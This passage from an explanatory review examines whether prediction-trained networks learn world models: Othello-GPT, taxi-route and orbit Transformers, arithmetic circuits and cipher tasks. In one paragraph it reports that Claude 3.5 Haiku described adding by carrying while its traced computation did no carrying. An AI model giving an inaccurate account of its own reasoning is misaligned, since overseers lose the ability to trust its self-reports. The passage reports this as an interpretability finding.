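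These experiments don't show whether the network considered its opponent's replies. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, presents evidence that a much stronger chess program, Leela Chess Zero, looks ahead in this way.

### Other architectures and stricter tests

Othello-GPT is one small network, so its internal board might have been a quirk of its design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games, including versions of T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on more than 20 million random games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With 2 million games, the error rates were between about 8 and 17 per cent. Models pretrained on ordinary text usually did worse than models trained from scratch.

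Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves in a row. If each move has a 0.1 per cent chance of being illegal, about 0.2 per cent of pairs should contain an illegal move. The models' error rates were between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent, even after training on all the random games. Making two legal moves requires keeping track of the board but no strategy, although Yuan and Søgaard treat this as a test of strategic planning.

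Their main evidence for a shared world model is that a linear map could align one model's activations with another's, usually with a similarity above 75 per cent. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two models given the same list of moves could have similar activations without either representing the board accurately. The models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games and chose illegal moves 24 to 38 per cent of the time on random games.

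Checking whether the top move is legal is also a lenient test of how close a network is to perfect prediction. Nearly all of Othello-GPT's top moves were legal. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability it gave to illegal moves. The total was small for most of the game but rose to 7.1 per cent by move 58, in the endgame. A perfect predictor would give these moves no probability, so the network's excess loss at that point must be at least 0.11 bits.

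### A board made of narrow rules

A probe can recover the board without showing how the network computed it. A short computer program would update the board after each move. Starting from the new disc, it would check each of the eight directions for a line of enemy discs ending in a friendly disc, and flip the enemy discs. The same instructions would work for any square.

In 2024 Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, including Karvonen, examined individual neurons in the network. They concluded in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network probably computes the board using many separate rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is often but not always right. For example, if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 contain discs, one neuron in the second layer pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". These three squares run down the board from A4, and D4 always contains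 a disc because it is a centre square.

The rule is a reasonable guess, because a disc played on A4 often captures discs below it, and these then count as "yours" for the next player. But the rule ignores the colours of the discs. The table shows three cases in which White plays A4 and Black moves next. In the second and third, A4 is legal because it captures discs along the top row instead.

| B4, C4 and D4 before the move | Correct labels after the move | What the rule gets wrong |
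|---|---|---|
| Black, black, white | Yours, yours, yours | Nothing |
| Black, black, black, with no white disc further down | Mine, mine, mine | All three |
| White, black, white | Yours, mine, yours | C4 |

When the rule is wrong, other neurons have to outweigh it. Lin and colleagues found that the network then reached the correct board only in later layers. They also found that the rule did not carry over to other parts of the board.

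The network's design makes it difficult to use a tidier method, such as updating the board one move at a time. As with the hidden Markov sources, a Transformer can't build each state from a finished version of the previous one. Updating the board this way would take about one layer per move, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes could read the board even from a version of Othello-GPT with only one layer. One comment on Lin and colleagues' analysis suggests that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best that this architecture can do.

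The network also seems to choose legal moves using narrow rules. According to Lin and colleagues, 1,036 patterns make a move legal, each an empty square, then a line of enemy discs, then a friendly disc. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which is useful because corners and edges are rarely legal early on.

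In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this account more systematically by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. To see whether the network depended on these rules, the researchers switched off the neurons that responded to a pattern that made a particular move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal.

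The rules therefore affect the predictions, but the move usually kept much of its probability without them, so something else must also contribute. Singh and colleagues cite other work that found circuits which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't consist of narrow rules. Lin and colleagues said they couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside the heuristics.

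### Whether this is a world model

*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a game by its starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how each move changes the board. A complete world model of Othello would represent the current board and apply both rules. Othello-GPT does represent the board, and the edits show that it uses that representation, even for boards that no game could produce.

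Narrow rules can be a good substitute for the general rule about legal moves. Because the board is finite, a complete list of the 1,036 patterns would correctly identify the legal moves in every position. The rule for updating the board is harder to replace because its effects depend on the whole history of captures. To track the board, the network relies on guesses that have to correct one another.

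Othello-GPT has a world model, if that means an internal representation of the state of things and how it changes, which the network uses to predict. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical analysis, also counts the network's representation of the board as an internal model of an external state. But this model is much less general than the one a person gets from reading the rules. A person who understands captures in column 4 also understands them in column 5, and could play on a 10 × 10 board. The network has to learn many of its rules separately for each part of the board, so its accuracy may depend on how often each situation appeared in training.

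The network also represents some squares better than others. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divided the squares in each position into those that affected which moves were legal and those that didn't. Probes recovered the first group more accurately at every layer, which may explain why some inductive-bias tests on Othello have found the model's representation of the board fragile. Probes still recovered the second group better than chance, even though those squares didn't affect the next prediction.

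Rofin and colleagues traced this to two other effects of training. The network learns to prepare information early because doing so reduces the loss on later moves, as janus conceded in a footnote. It also uses the same parameters at every move, so a calculation learned because it helps at one move also runs at moves where it doesn't. Next-token training can therefore produce more of a world model than predicting the next token requires.

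### Why games are an easy case

Of the three steps in a limit argument, these results best support the one about mechanism. Training on moves alone produced a representation of the board, and changing that representation changed the predictions. But a limit argument needs the stronger claim that correct output requires this structure, and Nanda and colleagues found evidence against that claim in the second half of the game. From about move 30, the network often computed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, simpler clues may be enough to identify the legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions at this stage, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler clues.

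On random Othello games, the network's predictions came close to perfect except in the endgame, but this took about 20 million training games. After training on the human games, Othello-GPT's top move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. Nearly all the tests used games of the same kind as the training data, so they hardly tested whether the predictions would hold up on other kinds. Two tests went slightly further, using C5 openings missing from the training data and unreachable boards, and the network passed both.

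Ordinary text makes all three steps harder. A list of moves determines the Othello board, whereas a paragraph reveals only a little about its writer and the events it describes. The Othello board also affects almost every token. Suppose 40 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal moves. A predictor that knew only which squares were empty would have a loss of log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits, while the perfect predictor would have a loss of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Ignoring the colours of the discs would therefore add 2 bits to the loss on that move, and similar amounts on many others. Many skills matter for only a tiny fraction of web text, so learning them reduces the average loss far less and training is less likely to produce them.

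## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: good prediction without a coherent world model

Othello-GPT predicted legal moves well and represented the board, even though it computed the board from many narrow rules. Other networks have predicted just as accurately with a much worse model of the world that produced their data. The main examples come from two studies led by Keyon Vafa, one on taxi routes and one on planetary orbits.

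### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned records of New York taxi rides into sequences of directions. Each sequence gives the pickup and drop-off intersections, then moves such as "north" or "southwest", then an end token. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the network is given only the sequences.

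They made three training sets, one with the shortest route for each trip, one with the shortest route after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and one with random walks. They trained Transformers with between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters. For pairs of intersections not in the training data, 96 to 99 per cent of generated routes were legal and reached the destination. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The top-ranked next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases.

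Exact prediction would have been enough to establish that the models had recovered the map. Vafa and colleagues prove that if, after every legal sequence, a model gives positive probability to all the legal next tokens and no others, then it can generate all the legal sequences and no others. The proof is valid in the limit of perfect prediction, but it fails when prediction is only almost exact.

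Their counterexample is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board. But a move is illegal only when its column is full, so the model's prediction is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

### Same place, same continuations

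A better test uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation is legal after only one of the histories, though that continuation may be many steps long.

Suppose a street has four crossings, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, and a driver starts at crossing 1.

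| Moves so far | Crossing reached | Legal next moves | Is "east, east" legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 2 | East or west | Yes |
| East, east, west | 2 | East or west | Yes |
| East, east | 3 | East or west | No |

Testing single moves can't distinguish the three histories, because the same next moves are legal after all of them. Testing two moves in a row distinguishes crossing 3 from crossing 2. A model that allows "east, east" after the first history but not after the second treats the same crossing as two different places, which Vafa and colleagues call a compression error. A model that allows it after the third history confuses two different crossings, which is a distinction error.

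In the Manhattan taxi task, a state is the current intersection and the destination. The researchers counted a turn as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1 per cent. They also tested detours by replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one on some fraction of steps. The destination always remained reachable.

| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
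|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

A model with a true map would score 1 or 100 per cent on every measure. The random-walk model scored 1.00 on compression when the test used only the next turn, but 0.50 when it used whole continuations.

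The compression test is very strict, however. For each pair of routes to the same state, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked every turn after the other, and a single disagreement counted as failure. If continuations average 40 turns, that makes 1,200 checks per pair, and independent disagreements on about one turn in 1,700 would fail half of the pairs. So a model can score 0.50 with excellent average predictions, and the score doesn't mean that half the map is wrong.

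Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm followed the real streets where it could. When a route included an impossible turn, the algorithm added the street that let the route continue for longest. The resulting maps had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, the researchers corrupted as many valid routes as the random-walk model had got wrong, by changing a direction at random. The map drawn from these looked much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's mistakes were more than occasional slips.

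These maps came from routes between random pairs of intersections rather than typical taxi trips. Between 65 and 80 per cent of those routes were valid, compared with more than 95 per cent on typical trips. The algorithm also had to draw a single map even if the model's routes were not consistent with one.

The training data mattered as much in Othello. Othello-GPT trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and its share of legal games fell from 100 to 5 per cent when random moves were made at 10 per cent of turns. The version trained on random games scored 0.98, and the random moves barely affected it. Random games include many positions that good players avoid, so they contain more evidence about the rules.

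### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the positions at regular intervals, and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

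They then trained the network further to output the force on a planet. When it saw 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. The search found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), so distance had no effect. As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

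The control had an advantage because the network couldn't infer a planet's mass from positions, since that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. To reduce this problem, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true forces from each test system, so that only the distance varied within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Its predictions still implied the wrong law, with the force proportional to *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

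But predicting these orbits did not require Newton's law. The simulations left out the forces between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Three exact positions are enough to determine an ellipse when one focus is known, and Kepler's rule for how fast a planet moves along it then gives the planet's later positions. A predictor could have used Kepler's method and had zero excess loss, so the mechanism step fails here even in the ideal case.

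### Making a network use the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to details of the setup. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens' representations start out random, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than distant ones. After training, the best linear map from these representations to the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud.

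Rounding also hides the force. If a planet's last two positions are known and the time step Δ*t* is short, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \;\approx\; 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms extend the planet's path in a straight line, and gravity enters through the acceleration **a** in the last term. Each bin was 1/70 of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and half of the training sequences used steps of one week. For a planet at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, the last term is about one bin. At ten times that distance it is about a hundredth of a bin, so a few rounded positions contain almost no information about the force. A predictor has to use a long stretch of the orbit, which favours fitting a curve.

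Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that the network's small errors wouldn't build up. With a long context, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they restricted its attention to the most recent positions, they found representations of Newton's forces. Their simplified simulations gave every sun the same mass, so the law was easier to find than in the 2025 study. They also chose the restriction knowing that Newton's laws are local in time. A developer who didn't know the right law might not know which restriction to impose.

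### Extrapolating from a few examples

The force experiment is one case of a more general test of a network's inductive bias, its tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when a few examples leave the right answer open. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network with the right world model should extrapolate according to the state of that world. To test this, they made 100 small datasets whose outputs depended only on the state, trained a separate copy of the network on each, and compared the copies' predictions for new inputs.

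For Othello, they gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1. One score measured how consistently a network gave the same prediction to different move orders that led to the same board. A second measured how well it separated different boards. Both run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. The Transformer scored 0.70 on the first whether or not it had been pretrained on Othello. Pretraining lowered its second score from 0.84 to 0.62.

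Part of the explanation is that the pretrained network tended to group together boards with the same legal moves. Its separation score was 0.46 for different boards that shared the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards whose legal moves differed. In a related experiment with Mamba, a network design that reads tokens in sequence, a model retrained to output the board often produced boards with some wrong squares but the right set of legal moves. Knowing the legal moves is enough to predict the next move in random play, but not the moves after it.

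Other results in the same paper soften this conclusion. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to tell which colour had more discs, the pretrained Transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, and one that started from random parameters was right 75.4 per cent of the time. The probes and edits described earlier also showed that Othello-GPT represents the board. So pretraining produces useful information about the board, but the network doesn't automatically use it to extrapolate from a hundred examples.

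### Rules that follow from other facts

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested whether networks learn rules such as "left undoes right". They built artificial worlds, usually with 1,024 states, in which each action moves the system from one state to another. The moves were random except that they obeyed a chosen rule. Under "left undoes right", for example, if left leads from state 2 to state 1, then right must lead from state 1 to state 2. They held out 5 per cent of the moves, all of which followed from the rule and the moves in the training data.

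In next-state training, the network saw a starting state, an action, the resulting state, another action and so on, and predicted each state from everything before it. It learned every move in the training data, but its accuracy on the held-out moves was no better than chance. In compositional training, the paths were the same but the network didn't see the intermediate states. It had to predict where "left, left" would lead from the starting state and the two actions alone. Its accuracy on held-out moves then averaged 96 per cent for three kinds of rule:

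- one action undoes another;
- two actions have the same result in either order;
- one action is equivalent to two others in succession, as a grandparent is a parent's parent.

Neither method taught the network that repeating an action a fixed number of times returns to the start.

Next-state training put little pressure on the network to learn the rule, because it could store each move separately. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, even the smallest network could have stored its list of moves about 60 times over. Detkov and Thomson tried larger networks, worlds and training runs, without success. Their largest network could have stored its larger world's moves about 180 times over, so these experiments don't show what would happen if memorizing the moves took up much of a network's capacity.

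Some held-out moves can be inferred only after inferring another held-out move. For the rule about order, compositional training on two-action paths gave 95 per cent accuracy on moves that needed one inference, 49 per cent on those that needed two, and 15 per cent on those that needed three. Training on four-action paths raised accuracy on two-inference moves to 95 per cent, but accuracy on the longest chains of inference stayed at about 20 per cent.

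They also fine-tuned language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 renamed people. Some models were trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Models trained on the first kind averaged 1 per cent accuracy on unseen facts that followed from the rules. Those trained on the second kind averaged 45 per cent for inverse relations, such as predecessor and successor, and 73 per cent for grandparents. Neither kind taught the models to infer a child from a parent, a failure that resembles the reversal curse. A parent can have several children, so the relation is not a strict inverse.

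Both groups trained on ordinary next-token prediction, so the objective alone can't explain the difference. Leaving out the intermediate person made the models combine facts. The grandparent result comes partly from a shortcut, though, because the second kind of sentence already links Dana to Vera. In the artificial worlds, removing such links cut accuracy from 92 to 50 per cent.

### Proposed remedies

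One proposed remedy is multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at each position instead of only the next. Two routes that lead to the same place have the same possible futures, so this should encourage the model to represent them similarly. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that it does, but with a side effect. Suppose the training data contain the paths A–C–E and B–D–E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict E two steps after A can also strengthen the move from A to D, which doesn't exist. On an artificial street network, predicting four tokens ahead cut the total probability the model gave to legal moves from 99.8 to 98.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by also training each long-range prediction to match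 the model's internal state at the later position.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, similarly trained the network so that a small extra component could predict the network's next internal state from its current one and the next token. They prove that if both this prediction and next-token prediction are perfect, the internal state must be a belief state, which next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee in a Transformer.

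Both groups tested their methods on the Manhattan routes.

| Training | Compression score | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortest routes, 1% detours** | | |
| Next token only | 0.108 | 69.2% |
| Eight tokens | 0.114 | 71.6% |
| Eight tokens, matched to internal states | 0.143 | 73.3% |
| **Random walks, 75% detours** | | |
| Next token only | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens | 0.64 | 95% |
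| Next internal state | 0.71 | 95% |

The improvements are small compared with the effect of the training routes. More training also helped with the random walks: Teoh and colleagues went through the data six times instead of once, and ordinary next-token training then scored 0.65 on compression, compared with 0.50 in the 2024 study. After thirty passes through the shortest routes, the compression score was still about 0.1. Additional training seems to have brought the random-walk model closer to perfect prediction, but it couldn't provide the variety missing from the shortest routes.

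Gains on ordinary text were smaller still. In a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, predicting the next internal state raised average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks from 58.8 to 59.2 per cent, but it also raised perplexity on text like the training data from 10.52 to 10.88, or about 0.05 extra bits of loss per token.

Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, changed the architecture instead. STRIPS is a standard way to describe planning problems, in which each action requires certain facts to be true and makes other facts true or false. To decide whether somebody can walk through a door after the sequence "open door, close door", only the most recent action that affected the door matters. Standard attention spreads its weight over all the earlier actions. The alternative, called stick-breaking attention, reduces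 the weight on an action whenever a later one is also relevant:

$$S'(i,j) \;=\; S(i,j)\prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1}\bigl(1-S(i,k)\bigr)$$

Here *S*(*i*,*j*) is the relevance of action *j* to action *i*, between 0 and 1. If both door actions have a relevance of 1, closing the door gets a weight of 1 and opening it gets 0.

Transformers with this kind of attention learned the rules of five planning domains from sequences of actions alone. The researchers extracted those rules and gave them to ordinary planning software, which solved problems with new starting points and goals. Transformers with standard attention did not generalize to long sequences, but the rules extracted from one trained on short sequences did. However, the training data included invalid sequences labelled as invalid, and ordinary text rarely has such labels.

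### Whether a predictor owes more than its distribution

One reply to these results is that a network trained on prediction can be expected to answer correctly only on its training distribution. The definition of a perfect predictor supports this reply, since it covers only prompts that the source produces.

The reply is largely right for the shortest taxi routes. A perfect predictor of those routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that made the trip longer. The Myhill–Nerode test compares the turns the model allows with all legal turns, so a perfect predictor could score badly on it. The sharp drop in performance under detours also comes from gaps in what the training data covered, and is compatible with perfect performance on the training task.

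The reply works less well for the random walks, which could include nearly any legal route. A perfect predictor of that data should recognize when two routes lead to the same place, provided that the legal turns stay above the 1 per cent threshold. The network's errors on that test therefore arise mostly because it falls short of perfect prediction, with the excess loss spread too thinly for the next-turn test to detect.

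The reply is also right about the orbits, because Kepler's method predicts them correctly. But accepting the reply means giving up Sutskever's inference from prediction to understanding. If the orbit model never needed Newton's law, its accuracy isn't evidence that it discovered the reality behind the orbits.

### What the small models imply for large ones

These networks refute the general claim that very accurate prediction requires a coherent model of the source. They are much weaker evidence about how often large language models lack one.

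A large language model's training data differ in ways that probably help. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, whereas a language model's data also include physics textbooks that state Newton's law, and learning the law helps it predict those passages. Ordinary text also leaves out many intermediate steps, and Detkov and Thomson found such omissions useful. And a language model can't memorize most of its corpus, so it benefits more from rules that replace many separate facts than a network with spare capacity did.

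Direct tests of large models found some of the same problems. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues could be true. It scored 0.21 on this test, called compression, and the other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

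In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times, along with the size of the force at ten of those times, and asked them to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them did not match Newton's law. The prompt called the force values "outcomes" and didn't mention force, so the models had to recognize what the values were before they could use what they knew about force. Newer models have replaced all of those tested in both studies, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

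## Arithmetic and ciphers: exact rules learned approximately

The taxi and orbit networks predicted well without learning the rules behind their data, partly because they rarely needed those rules to predict it. Sums and simple ciphers are a fairer test. A few lines of code can add any two numbers or decode any message whose letters have all been shifted the same distance along the alphabet, but nobody knows a practical way to recover Yudkowsky's 300-digit primes. Wherever people write correct sums and decodings, a perfect predictor would produce them too. Real models often do, but the methods researchers have found inside them differ from those taught at school, and the models' accuracy can depend on how common the question and its answer are in ordinary text.

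### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four open-weight language models do arithmetic, using 226 − 68 as their running example. Because the models represent whole numbers up to some limit (1,000 for Llama 3) as single tokens, they have to produce 158 in one step, with no written working.

In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. Neurons in the second half of the network then built up the answer, which a linear probe could recover only from about layer 16 of 32 onward. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on a given operation.

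Most of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to particular remainders, to numbers with certain digits in certain places, or to two equal numbers. The table combines the subtraction neuron's rule with two invented rules of the kinds the researchers found.

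| Rule that 226 − 68 satisfies | Answers the rule favours |
|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 150, 151, … 180 |
| Result has the form 1_8 | 108, 118, … 198 |
| Result leaves remainder 5 when divided by 9 | 5, 14, … 149, 158, 167, … |

The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158. Each real neuron adds a little to the scores of certain answers rather than strictly eliminating the others, and the correct answer usually ends up with the highest total.

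Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to such a pattern. To test whether the patterns mattered, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and usually fell less on other sums.

The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the sums it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. On the wrong sums, the neurons had given the correct answer slightly less support in total. In Pythia-6.9B, which has saved copies from different stages of training, the rules built up gradually, and the researchers found no sign that a different method had come first.

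### Numbers on a set of dials

A 2025 study of two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, reached a different conclusion. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that the models' activations for a number *a* between 0 and 99 closely follow a linear map of nine quantities:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

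The first quantity places the number on a line. Each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle with *T* marks, like a clock face. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the researchers call this a generalized helix. To add two numbers, a model could move around each circle by the first number of marks and then by the second.

| Marks on the dial | 36 points to | 59 points to | After both turns |
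|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The dial with 100 marks is not enough by itself, because its marks are only 3.6 degrees apart and a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The marks on the ten-mark dial are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. The line separates 95 from 195, which point to the same mark on every dial.

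To check that the models used this helix structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, then replaced its activations for that number with the ones their formula gives for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the true activations. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moved the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 then built a helix for the total, and layers 19 to 27 turned it into an answer.

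They couldn't find the step that creates the new helix. Adding two angles α and β requires something like

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and they suspect that the network computes this, but they were unable to isolate the calculation. The evidence is therefore good for what goes into the addition and what comes out, and weaker for the clock-like turning in between.

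### Two paths for 36 + 59

Anthropic researchers examined the same sort of problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which also describes how the model plans rhymes, built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million more interpretable features. They traced which features led to each answer and then changed those features in the real model to check the result. For 36 + 59, they found two paths running side by side:

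1. One path worked roughly. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" led to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. The other path handled only the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".
3. Later features combined the two. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The rough path doesn't need to be exact, because 85 and 105 are well away from 92. But if it had given 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. A model that adds this way should therefore sometimes be wrong by exactly ten.

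When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is how people explain addition in the training text, but the researchers found no such carrying in the computation they traced. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition and to do it through different processes.

The last-digit feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign. In a list of academic references, it became active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So the model reuses this small addition table in different contexts, which makes the table more general than a memorized answer to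 "36 + 59". The researchers say that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that favours totals ending in 5 could be reading the ten-mark dial, and one that favours totals between 150 and 180 could be reading the line or the slow dial. The rough path and the last-digit path in Claude also look like a slow dial and a fast one. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves with their four periods to about 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons, and the fitted versions achieved roughly 75 per cent of the real neurons' performance.

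The two accounts still differ on whether a general procedure exists. The dial account describes a single operation that works for every pair of numbers, while the other describes a large collection of separately learned rules. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as only part of that collection, and some of their patterns, such as remainders after division by 7 or 13, don't correspond to any of the four dials. The dial account also has gaps. On division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix explained less than a standard statistical summary of the activations. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, and the evidence for the dials was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B.

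Errors in addition suggest that at least the older models did not learn a perfectly general procedure. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5 per cent of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent, and all three were less accurate on larger numbers. Lack of storage can't explain the errors. Each answer is one of 199 numbers, so it takes at most 7.6 bits to store. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the entire table would fit in about 21,000 of GPT-J's 6 billion parameters.

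The Transformer design does not rule out exact addition. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) describe a Transformer that adds *n*-digit integers using a method they verified completely, including for rare edge cases. They wanted a model with no known way to fail, whereas pretraining minimizes average loss over all kinds of human writing.

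### Common ciphers and rare ones

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "Well" becomes "Ygnn". The same method undoes a shift of 3 and a shift of 2, so a model that had learned the rule should do about equally well on both.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt contained the shift, an example and a sentence to decode. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and about 50 per cent with a shift of 13. It decoded 2 per cent with a shift of 2, and less than 3 per cent with every other shift. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are also the most common in web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

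They found the same pattern in pairs of tasks that differ in how often people write about them.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join letters from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Calculate a formula | (9/5)*x* + 32 | 33% | (7/5)*x* + 31 | 0% |

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. As a control, McCoy and colleagues had the models sort numbers in ascending and descending order, which web text mentions about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82 and 80 per cent.

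The answer's own probability mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of sentences taken from news articles, but 13 per cent of sentences that were jumbles of unlikely words. When reversing a list of words, it was right 97 per cent of the time for likely answers and 53 per cent for unlikely ones. In counting tasks, accuracy was more closely related to how common the number was than to how large it was. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29.

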